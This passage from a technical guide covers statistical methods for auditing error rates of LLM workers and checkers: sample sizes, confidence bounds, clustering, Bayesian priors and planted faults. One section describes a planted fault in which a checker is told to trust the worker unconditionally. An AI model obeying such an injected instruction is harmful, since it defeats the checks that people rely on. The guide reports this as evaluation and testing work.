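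The estimates showed almost no bias under any allocation. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the truth, was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under oracle Neyman allocation. The oracle version uses the true variance of each group, which auditors don't have in practice, but it shows the best precision available with those groups.

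By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation therefore made 200 labels as precise as about 250 random ones, whereas equal allocation made them only as precise as about 75. GPT-5.5's confidence values were bunched together, so equal allocation put many labels in small groups and too few in the groups that contained most of the answers.

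Equal allocation did better than proportional in the worked example because the small group contained 100 of the 145 errors. Neither ranking holds in general. Before labeling starts, a designer can put a few plausible error rates into the variance formula and see which allocation keeps the variance low across all of them. The simulation had an exact answer key, so the errors in its estimates come only from sampling.

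### When nobody drew the sample at random

Sometimes the only labels available come from complaints or a reviewer's own choices. They still set limits on the rate if the unlabeled outputs could be anything from all correct to all wrong:

- lowest possible rate = wrong outputs found ÷ N
- highest possible rate = (wrong outputs found + unlabeled outputs) ÷ N

These limits are usually far apart. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Depending on how many of the other 362 are flawed, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 82/500 (16.4%) to 444/500 (88.8%).

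Such limits give the range that the labels allow with no assumption about the unlabeled outputs, and Choi and colleagues point out that they are not confidence intervals. They narrow only when people label more outputs or make an assumption about the unlabeled ones. For example, if the unreviewed problems are flawed no more often than the reviewed ones, the upper limit falls to 59.4%. That assumption is plausible for this benchmark, since tests that reject correct solutions make a problem harder to solve. It is riskier for confident LLM outputs that nobody has checked, as Liu and colleagues' study showed with its top-scoring answers.

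### Drawing a sample from production logs

1. List every surviving output for one role and version over a fixed period. Include a checker's fails as well as its passes, and list each output once.
2. Sort the outputs into a few groups using information recorded before labeling, such as task type, the checker's verdict or confidence. Keep outputs with no confidence score in the list, either as their own group or, as Dobi and colleagues do with missing risk scores, by giving them the median score.
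3. Divide the labels among the groups, with at least two for each group so that its variance can be estimated. The next section covers the total number and the adjustment for outputs that come from the same task.
4. Select outputs within each group with a random-number generator. Save the seed, the group sizes and each output's probability of selection.
5. Label every selected output. Replacing one that is hard to judge would bring back the bias that random selection removed, so mark it undecided instead.
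6. Treat complaints in one of two ways. Either label all the outputs that drew complaints and make them a separate group with a selection probability of 1, or leave them in their ordinary groups and count only those that the random draw selects.
7. Compute the weighted rate, and keep the individual labels and weights so that others can repeat the calculation.

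## How many outputs to audit

The number of labels an audit needs depends mostly on the error rate it has to rule out. A later section explains how the design determines that rate. In the simplest case, auditors label a random sample of independent outputs, make no labeling mistakes, and find no errors in the outputs.

### The zero-error rule

If a worker gets a share δ of its surviving outputs wrong, n randomly chosen outputs are all correct with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ were 1%, an audit of 100 outputs would find no errors 37% of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that δ is lower. An audit of 299 outputs would find none just under 5% of the time, so if all 299 are correct, the auditors can conclude with 95% confidence that δ is below 1%.

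In general, n clean labels rule out, with 95% confidence, every δ for which

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ when δ is small, the required n is roughly 3/δ, so n clean labels give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon still can't exclude a risk of nearly 3%. By the exact formula, the 17 proofs that experts accepted in the *QED* audit rule out only error rates above 16%.

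| Wrong-output rate to rule out | Clean labels needed | Time at five minutes per label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Raising the confidence level is cheap by comparison. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and ruling out 1% takes 459 clean labels.

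Auditors need slightly fewer labels when the log is small, because each label also reduces the number of outputs left unchecked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work this out in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for filters that may miss relevant documents, and the same arithmetic applies to wrong outputs in a log. Finding no errors in N(1 − 0.05^(1/w)) labeled outputs is enough to rule out w or more wrong outputs among N with 95% confidence. For ten wrong outputs among 1,000, that is 259 labels instead of 299. The smaller number is enough only for conclusions about that log, so a designer who wants to know how the worker will do on future tasks of the same kind still needs 299.

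They also prove a limit on how much careful choice of outputs can reduce the number. Their lower bound covers any audit that is valid however the errors are distributed, including one that picks each output based on the labels so far. Suppose such an audit wrongly certifies a bad log at most 5% of the time and certifies a perfect one at least 95% of the time. To rule out a 1% error rate, it must label at least 90 outputs on average when the log is perfect. Simple random sampling needs about 300, so no such audit can save more than about 70%.

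### When auditors find errors

Auditors who find k errors among n labels can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest error rate at which an audit of that size would have at least a 5% chance of finding k errors or fewer. With k = 0 this is the zero-error rule again, and the bound is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With one error the bound is about 4.74/n, and with two about 6.30/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes 473 labels if one is wrong and 628 if two are. Statisticians call the bound exact because it comes from the binomial distribution and its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% at any sample size. The coverage can be higher, so the bound is often a little cautious.

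The more familiar normal interval, also called the Wald interval, fails badly here. Its upper limit at 95% confidence is

δ̂ + 1.645 √(δ̂(1 − δ̂)/n)

If auditors find no errors, δ̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The upper limit on the worker's error rate would then be 0%, even if auditors had labeled only ten outputs. The limit is still too low with one error in 299 outputs, where the formula gives 0.9% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.6%.

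A plan that tolerates no errors will often fail a good worker. If the worker's true error rate is 0.1%, an audit of 299 outputs has a 74% chance of finding no errors. If the rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance is only 22%. A plan that allows two errors in 628 labels would pass the first worker 97% of the time and the second 39% of the time. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how good the designer expects the worker to be, and a worker only slightly better than the target may need thousands.

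These bounds give every label equal weight. For a stratified sample with unequal weights, a simple substitute is to split the 5% among the groups, as described below for roles, then compute a bound for each group, multiply it by the group's share of the log, and add the results.

### Several roles at once

A designer with ten roles needs all ten bounds to hold at the same time. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%.

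The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the roles. With ten roles, each gets 0.5%, so the condition becomes (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.005. Ruling out a 1% error rate then takes 528 clean labels per role instead of 299, or 5,280 in all instead of 2,990. This works even if the audits aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of ten events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The number of labels per role grows slowly as roles are added, and a hundred roles would need 757 each.

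If the target is fixed in advance, the designer can use fewer labels by testing the roles in a fixed order, at the risk of leaving some untested. The designer lists the roles before labeling, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this method for a series of nested filters, and the underlying principle is standard in statistics. A bad role can be certified only if the first bad role on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Ten roles then need only 299 clean labels each. But if the third role fails, the other seven get no certificate, however good they are, so it makes sense to start the list with the roles most likely to pass.

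With either method, auditors can't reuse labels that helped shape the system. If engineers read the errors in an audit and rewrite the worker's prompt, auditors need a fresh sample to certify the new prompt.

### When several outputs come from one prompt

Ten answers to one prompt can all be wrong for the same reason. They then carry much less information than ten answers to different prompts. If auditors label n outputs, with m from each prompt, the effective sample size is

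n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors on two outputs from the same prompt. If ρ is 0, an error on one answer is no guide to the others, and every label counts in full. If ρ is 1, the answers to a prompt are always all right or all wrong, so each prompt counts once.

An automatic checker's errors on answers to the same math problem can be highly correlated. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 24,998 math problems eight times each, and rule-based programs compared the answers with the reference solutions. Across all problems, the correlation between a program's errors on answers to the same problem was 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560). Eight answers to one problem therefore count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers.

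At that correlation, 2,400 labels spread over 300 prompts would be equivalent to about 510 independent labels. If all were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.59%, compared with 0.12% for 2,400 independent labels. One label on each of the 300 prompts would give 1.0%, so the other 2,100 labels add little. Unlimited answers to the same 300 prompts would be equivalent to at most 300/0.53, or about 566, independent labels. It is much better to label one answer from each of many prompts.

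The correlation of 0.53 is an average over very different cases. Xin found a correlation of about zero for answers whose main complication was a unit written as text or a percent sign, 0.38 for plain small numbers, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In a partial run with a larger model, the overall correlation was 0.66. Xin warns that some of the correlation may come from hard problems producing more errors rather than from the answers' shared format. The cause doesn't matter for an audit, because the labels carry overlapping information either way. But a correlation measured on rule-based math checkers may not carry over to an LLM that reviews code, so auditors should estimate ρ for the role they are auditing.

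Auditors can't estimate ρ from an audit that found no errors, because ρ is undefined when there are no errors to correlate. They can use an estimate from an earlier audit of the same role, or avoid needing ρ by counting bad prompts, meaning those with at least one wrong labeled answer. If none of the 300 prompts is bad, auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all prompts are. The share of wrong answers can't exceed the share of bad prompts, so δ is below 1% too. This bound is looser than the 0.59% above, but it needs no assumption about ρ. It is also safer, because the formula for effective sample size describes the variance of an average and is only an approximation when used in the zero-error rule.

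Prompts may themselves come in clusters. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Treating each repository as one cluster cut this to 3.5%. The unit to count is the largest group within which errors are likely to share a cause.

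### When an audit may stop early

Auditors can stop as soon as the plan fails. If the plan requires 299 clean labels and the 40th is wrong, the plan has already failed, so stopping there can't produce a false certificate.

Extending an audit until the worker passes makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose auditors plan for 299 labels with no errors, find one error, and continue to 473, where one error is acceptable. If they find a second, they continue to 628, where two are acceptable. Each size is correct if it is fixed in advance. But a worker with a true error rate of exactly 1% now has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. Checking after every label raises that rate further.

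A confidence sequence solves this. It gives an interval after each label, with at least a 95% probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. Auditors can check the interval as often as they like and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

One way to construct a sequence is to bet against each possible value of the rate. To test the claim that δ is 1% or more, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on every label at odds that would be fair if δ were exactly 1%. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Auditors can therefore reject the claim as soon as the gambler has $20.

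The size of the bets determines how errors affect the audit. Staking everything on "correct" each time is the zero-error rule. The gambler multiplies the money by 1/0.99 with each "correct" label and reaches $20 after 299, but a single "wrong" label leaves nothing. A gambler who stakes half each time needs 595 labels if there are no errors, but can continue after an error. Each "wrong" label halves the money, and about 138 "correct" labels win it back. The audit then ends after 734 labels with one error and 872 with two. Fixed-size audits need 473 and 628, and the betting audit needs more because it can stop at any time.

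Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in 200 simulated evaluations, checking the intervals after every episode up to 3,000. The usual 95% normal intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Their confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, although its final intervals were wider on average. The guarantee holds only if the agent stays unchanged during the audit and the tasks are independent draws, so a confidence sequence doesn't remove the clustering problem. For K agents or roles, the 5% error probability is again divided equally among the K sequences.

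The number of labels a confidence sequence needs depends heavily on how it is constructed. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) replayed audits of datasets whose labels experts had already corrected, including 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya and the image dataset ReImageNet. They aimed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. For the confidence sequences, the label counts are medians over 100 audits.

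| Method | Valid if stopped at any time | Labels, Kenyan records | Labels, ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sequence, adaptive choice of records | Yes | 603 | 1,394 |
| New sequence, random choice | Yes | 814 | 1,539 |
| Older sequence, random choice | Yes | 4,021 | 2,216 |
| Normal interval, using the true variance | No | 1,481 | 748 |
| Serfling's inequality, a guaranteed bound for a fixed sample size | No | 4,154 | 4,112 |

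The new method predicts the labels that experts haven't checked and uses each new label to correct the prediction. On the Kenyan data, where errors cluster strongly by camera station, it needed fewer labels than even the normal interval. On ReImageNet it needed almost twice as many. A similar reduction is likely in an audit of LLM outputs only if something in the log, such as the task type, predicts errors well. A margin of 2 points is far too wide to show that a rate is below 1%, so these counts are useful for comparing the methods but not for deciding how many outputs such an audit needs.

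### Rates too low to certify by sampling

At five minutes per label, three million labels would take one person about 125 years of full-time work. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same obstacle for flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, testers would wait about 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

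Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system normally receives one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. LLM systems may seem to qualify, because software can run and grade thousands of tasks in parallel. But someone has to know which answers are right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this check often takes longer than the run itself. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once cheap computing makes testing fast, the main doubt is whether the test oracle, the component that decides what counts as correct, can be trusted. An automatic labeler that misses one error in ten can't support a claim about one in a million by running three million times. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that their work set a fixed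 numerical limit, because how low a failure rate people can certify depends on the system and on the evidence they can gather.

A designer who wants the error rate of a majority vote has to audit the vote's results, because multiplying the workers' error rates gets around the limit only if their errors are independent. Three workers that are each wrong 1% of the time would produce a wrong majority on only 0.03% of claims with independent errors, but on as many as 1.5% if they tend to fail on the same claims. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish independence at very low error rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe even if the errors were not independent. In one of their examples, two programs fail together a thousand times as often as independence implies, yet a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. Existing experiments also cast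 doubt on independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict.

### What earlier evidence can add

Auditors usually know something about δ before they start, perhaps from auditing the previous version or knowing that a similar worker did well. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over δ, and updates it with the audit's labels. The result is the probability that δ is below the target, which the confidence bounds above don't provide.

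A simple version treats the prior as extra labels. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne cites a Bayesian rule of three, 3/(n + b), where n is the number of new clean labels and b is the number of clean labels the prior is worth. If earlier evidence is worth 200 clean labels, about 100 more give a bound of 1%. This helps little with very low rates. To reach a bound of one in a million with 3,000 new labels, the prior would have to be worth 2,997,000.

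*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion for testing time. Observers who start with no useful knowledge and see a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. If they believe after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, they must have more or less believed it from the start.

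A good record with similar systems seldom justifies such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past use of a development method as a trial that either met its target or didn't. After n successes in n trials, with no other evidence, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful workers would therefore justify only 92% confidence in the eleventh, before allowing for ways it might differ from them.

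The upper limit also depends on which uninformative prior is used. After 299 audited outputs with no errors, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.0% on the error rate, while the also common Jeffreys prior gives 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such conflicts to argue for priors based on existing knowledge. It also warns against using a deliberately cautious upper limit as the best estimate in later decisions. That is a reason to run a reliability model over the whole range of plausible error rates.

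People can often defend only part of a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews, they specify that part and assume the worst about the rest. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the procedure as updating every prior that fits the evidence and reporting the least favorable answer.

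Suppose a designer is 90% sure, on good grounds, that δ is at most 0.1%, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1%. In the worst case, δ is exactly 0.1% with probability 0.9 and just over 1% with probability 0.1. After n clean labels, the odds in favor of the lower rate are 9 × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 83 clean labels. A designer who started only 50% sure would need 326, more than the zero-error rule requires. If the target were one in a million, a designer who was already 90% sure that δ is at most one in ten million would still need about 830,000.

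Correlated outputs can also weaken a Bayesian case for reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and finds that, when the earlier evidence is weak, further successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. A very long series of successes may mean that failures are rare, or that each test closely repeats the one before.

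Bayesian intervals don't automatically let auditors stop whenever they like, either. Lin and colleagues tried a Bayesian shortcut on the Kenyan records, this time to estimate a biodiversity score to within 5%. It needed a median of only 250 labels, and its interval contained the true score when it stopped in 96 of 100 audits. But the intervals contained the true score at every check in only 71 of the 100.

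## Measuring a checker's two kinds of error

Auditors can bound a checker's wrong-output rate as they do a worker's, but that single rate doesn't distinguish passing wrong items from failing correct ones. A checker's false-pass rate is the share of wrong items it passes, and its false-fail rate is the share of correct items it fails. Like the wrong-output rate, both exclude items on which the checker gives no verdict.

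Checkers with similar overall scores can make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined frontier models that check agents' work against a list of requirements. The models sometimes accepted partial evidence that a requirement was met, which produces false passes. They also sometimes invented requirements, which produces false fails. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as mandatory. On average, the errors of the three best models overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks.

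The two errors also cause different harm in the systems that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik model. A false pass from an AND check makes the system accept every claim in the group, whereas a false fail may leave all of them unsettled.

### How the share of wrong items changes the result

Suppose a checker has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 1%, and gives a verdict on 10,000 items.

| | 5% of items are wrong | 30% of items are wrong |
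|---|---|---|
| Wrong items passed | 150 of 500 | 900 of 3,000 |
| Correct items failed | 95 of 9,500 | 70 of 7,000 |
| Share of verdicts that are wrong | 245/10,000 = 2.45% | 970/10,000 = 9.7% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 150/9,555 = 1.6% | 900/7,830 = 11.5% |
| Share of fails that are wrong | 95/445 = 21% | 70/2,170 = 3.2% |

The checker is the same in both columns. With more wrong items, its passes become less trustworthy and its fails more so. Bayes' rule gives the general formulas. If q is the share of wrong items among those the checker receives, α its false-pass rate and β its false-fail rate, then:

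- share of verdicts that are wrong = qα + (1 − q)β
- share of passes that are wrong = qα / (qα + (1 − q)(1 − β))
- share of fails that are wrong = (1 − q)β / ((1 − q)β + q(1 − α))

The second formula divides the share of all items that are wrong and pass by the share of all items that pass. The third does the same for items that fail.

For a checker, equation 68 estimates the wrong-output rate in the first formula, so the estimate holds only for the mix of items in the audited log. This rate can also make a useless checker look good. If 2% of items are wrong, a checker that passes everything gives the wrong verdict on 2% of items, while one that catches 90% of the wrong items but rejects 3% of the correct ones gives the wrong verdict on 3.1%.

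When one check covers several claims, q is the share of groups with at least one wrong claim. If 5% of claims are wrong, independently, then 18.5% of groups of four contain an error (1 − 0.95⁴).

The error rate a designer needs depends on what the system does with the checker's verdict. If the system delivers every output that passes, the designer needs the share of passing outputs that are wrong. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that turns a written planning problem into equations and solver code. A common check compares the code's optimal value with a reference value. Up to 31.1% of the outputs that passed this check still misstated the problem, depending on which LLM wrote the code.

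If the system discards or redoes every item the checker fails, the designer needs to know what share of those items were correct. In the table's first column, that share is about a fifth.

A designer comparing designs needs α and β themselves, because a better worker or an extra filter changes q. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a checker's accuracy poorly predicted how much it would improve a worker. The paper recommends subtracting the worker's accuracy from the share of passed answers that are correct. The difference estimates the improvement if the worker keeps trying until an answer passes. For the checker in the table, the difference is 3.4 percentage points with the better worker (98.4 − 95) and 18.5 with the worse one (88.5 − 70).

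### Why false passes are hard to count

Only wrong outputs can be used to estimate the false-pass rate, and good workers produce few of them. If 2% of outputs are wrong, auditors must label 5,000 random outputs on average to find 100 wrong ones (100/0.02), and about 5,850 to have a 95% chance of finding that many. At five minutes per label, 5,000 labels take about 417 hours.

Even 100 wrong outputs give only a rough estimate of a checker's false-pass rate. If the checker passed 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21% to 40%. The same audit would contain about 4,900 correct outputs, and if the checker failed 1% of those, the interval for its false-fail rate would run from about 0.7% to 1.3%. In an audit of 300 outputs, only about six would be wrong, and even if the checker failed all six, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 39%.

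### Oversampling suspicious outputs

Auditors can find wrong outputs faster by labeling more of the outputs that the checker failed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. The checker in the table fails 140 of them, along with 98 correct outputs, and passes the other 9,762, which include 60 wrong ones. Labeling all 238 fails finds the 140 wrong outputs that the checker caught but none of the 60 it missed. A random sample of 500 passes will contain only about three of those 60.

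Each wrong output in that sample stands for about 19.5 in the log (9,762/500). Three of them give an estimated false-pass rate of 59/(59 + 140), or about 30%, the correct rate. One would give 12%, and six would give 46%. The auditors have found more than 140 wrong outputs, but the estimate depends mostly on how many false passes are in the sample, where about three are expected. Weighting leaves only a slight bias, which comes from dividing one estimate by another. Without weights, the estimate would be about 3/143, or 2%.

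To find more of the false passes, auditors need a signal that the checker doesn't have, such as a second model's verdict. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), LLM reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The different model may have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Either way, auditors can use a second model's verdicts to help choose which outputs to label.

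Suppose a second model flags 500 of the 9,762 passes, including 40 of the 60 missed errors. If auditors label all 500 flagged passes and 500 of the others, the estimated false-pass rate will nearly always fall between 22% and 41%. Labeling 1,000 random passes instead would give a range of about 12% to 43%. Auditors need the unflagged sample because if they labeled only the flagged passes, they would miss every error that both models overlooked, and the estimate would be 40/180, or 22%.

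### Planting faults

Another way to get wrong items is to plant faults in correct outputs. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare to wait for in a live system. *Aegis*, a framework for generating errors in multi-agent systems, has produced 9,533 labeled runs by using an LLM to insert errors into successful ones. Auditors still have to confirm that each altered output is wrong, because some changes are harmless.

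In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting agents' responses or rerouting messages. They used GPT-5-mini to write the faults that had to look plausible. Their main measure is the share of previously solved tasks that a system still solves after the fault. Running on GPT-5, the code-writing system MetaGPT still solved 45% of these tasks after a planted false statement, 56% after an unworkable plan and over 93% after repeated or misdirected messages.

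These figures are not false-pass rates, because a system can recover from a fault its checker missed, or detect the fault and still fail. *MAS-FIRE* also measures how often a system reacts to the fault at all, which is closer to what an audit of a checker needs.

Some of the planted faults would be unsuitable for such an audit. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, one fault gives the checker an instruction to trust the worker unconditionally and then corrupts the worker's reasoning. With GPT-5, Table-Critic then solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3 it solved 71%, because that model often ignored the corrupted instruction. This tests how a checker responds to a bad prompt, so auditors who want to measure its ordinary false-pass rate should alter only the worker's output.

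The result also depends on the mix of faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in explanations of images, and all six models tested had the most trouble detecting omissions. Suppose a checker passes 5% of arithmetic slips and 60% of omissions. Auditors who plant equal numbers of each will measure a false-pass rate of 32.5%, but the rate in real use will be 54.5% if nine in ten of the worker's errors are omissions. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an added inspector agent recovered up to 96.4% of the planted errors, but an inspector could do much worse on a different mix.

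Planted faults also tend to be in easier tasks than the ones where workers fail on their own. Both *Aegis* and the main measure in *MAS-FIRE* start from successful runs, but a worker's own errors are concentrated in tasks it finds hard. With GPT-5, the shopping agents in *MAS-FIRE* solved only 37.8% of their tasks, so the main measure leaves out the 62% that they failed without a planted fault.

The number of faults per item also affects the measured detection rate. Song's material had five errors in each piece. If a checker has a 40% chance of noticing each error independently, it will notice at least one of the five 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Planting one fault per item gives a better estimate, unless the worker's real errors also come in groups.

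Planting defects can also distort the false-fail rate. Song's scoring counts a real defect as a false alarm if nobody planted it, which makes a careful reviewer look too strict. Li and colleagues avoid this by using separate sets of outputs. They count false alarms on 484 expert-validated reference solutions, test whether a checker can locate a known fault in 1,266 altered solutions, and measure detection of natural errors on 6,292 expert-labeled LLM solutions. But reference solutions may be tidier than an LLM's correct answers, so the false-fail rate could be higher in use.

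### Borrowing errors from a weaker model

Testing the checker on a weaker model's errors would make it look better than it is. A weaker model makes plenty of natural errors on the same tasks, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that such errors are easier to catch.

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both worker and checker. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The tasks were 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, all with known answers. Each model answered every problem 64 times. To compare the workers' errors fairly, they kept only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They then drew one wrong answer per model for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

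Checkers passed a larger share of wrong answers when the worker was stronger. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed the same trend in all three subjects, and so did two reasoning models tested separately. An LLM that examined 98,782 of the wrong answers found fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing conclusions in those from stronger models. In the cases the researchers read, strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

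Model strength may not explain the whole gap between 32% and 83%, because Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as the checker. Grading mistakes could also contribute. A strong model makes few real errors, so correct answers that the grader wrongly marks as errors make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Zhou and colleagues used several backup graders to limit this. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the trend is more likely than the exact rates to hold for newer models.

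This affects any comparison of designs that puts a new q into Bayes' rule but keeps the old α. Suppose a designer measures a false-pass rate of 32% with a weak worker, then switches to a strong one that gets 5% of items wrong. With the old false-pass rate and a false-fail rate of 1%, Bayes' rule predicts that 1.7% of passes will be wrong. If the checker actually passes 83% of the new worker's errors, the figure is 4.2%, only slightly below the 5% error rate without a checker.

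The false-fail rate can also change, mostly with problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems. One reason is that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false fails on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake.

### When a model checks its own answers

Borrowed error rates are especially misleading if the deployed system uses one model as both worker and checker. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh context, they passed an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones across five datasets.

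A lenient checker would pass many wrong answers whichever model wrote them. To test whether checkers were also more likely to pass their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six, without saying which model had written each one. This gave 122,364 judgments. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each worker's errors were. All six models were still more likely to pass their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that would pass 50% of comparable errors from other models would pass 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

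Part of this may come from models preferring their own answers, whether right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But the difference was clear for only three of the six models and slightly negative for two. Whatever the cause, an audit that uses other models' errors will underestimate the false-pass rate.

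Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

Lu and colleagues found a related pattern in text tasks. When models checked their own solutions, those that solved more problems tended to pass more of their own errors. When one model checked another's work, it passed more wrong answers if its own solutions resembled the worker's. Testing a checker on errors from a model that resembles it less than the deployed worker does can therefore make the checker look too good, even if that model is as strong as the worker.

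### Comparing substitute errors with real ones

Auditors can check a result from planted or borrowed errors against a smaller set of the deployed worker's own errors. Suppose a checker passes 10% of 500 planted faults but 12 of 30 natural errors. The 95% confidence interval for the natural errors runs from 23% to 59%, so the planted faults were too easy to catch, and the designer should use the interval from the natural errors. If the checker had passed only 4 of the 30, the interval would run from 4% to 31%, which is consistent with 10% but also with a rate three times as high.

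At a 2% error rate, finding 30 natural errors takes about 1,500 random labels. Auditors can reduce the labeling needed for later tests by saving every wrong output they find, along with its sampling weight. They can then run a new version of the checker on all the saved outputs without new labels, as long as the worker hasn't changed and nobody has used those outputs to tune the checker.

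## Correcting for mistakes by human auditors and LLM judges

The calculations so far assume that auditors label every output correctly. But people overlook bugs and misread proofs, and LLM judges that label outputs in their place also make mistakes. When wrong outputs are rare, a few labeling mistakes can outnumber them.

### The reported rate and the true rate

Two rates describe a labeler, human or LLM. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs that the labeler flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the labeler flags. If a share δ of the outputs is wrong, the labeler flags a share

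r = sδ + f(1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives the true rate:

δ = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill.

If 20 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, auditors who catch 90% of the wrong outputs (s = 0.9) and flag 1% of the correct ones (f = 0.01) will flag 18 wrong outputs and about 100 correct ones. They will report an error rate of about 1.2%, about six times the true rate of 0.2%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0118 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) is about 0.002. These auditors overstate any true rate below f/(f + 1 − s), which is about 9%, and understate any rate above it.

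### When the inversion breaks down

If s equals f, the denominator is zero. A labeler who flags 5% of both right and wrong items provides no information about δ. When s is only slightly larger than f, dividing by the small difference magnifies every sampling error in r, s and f.

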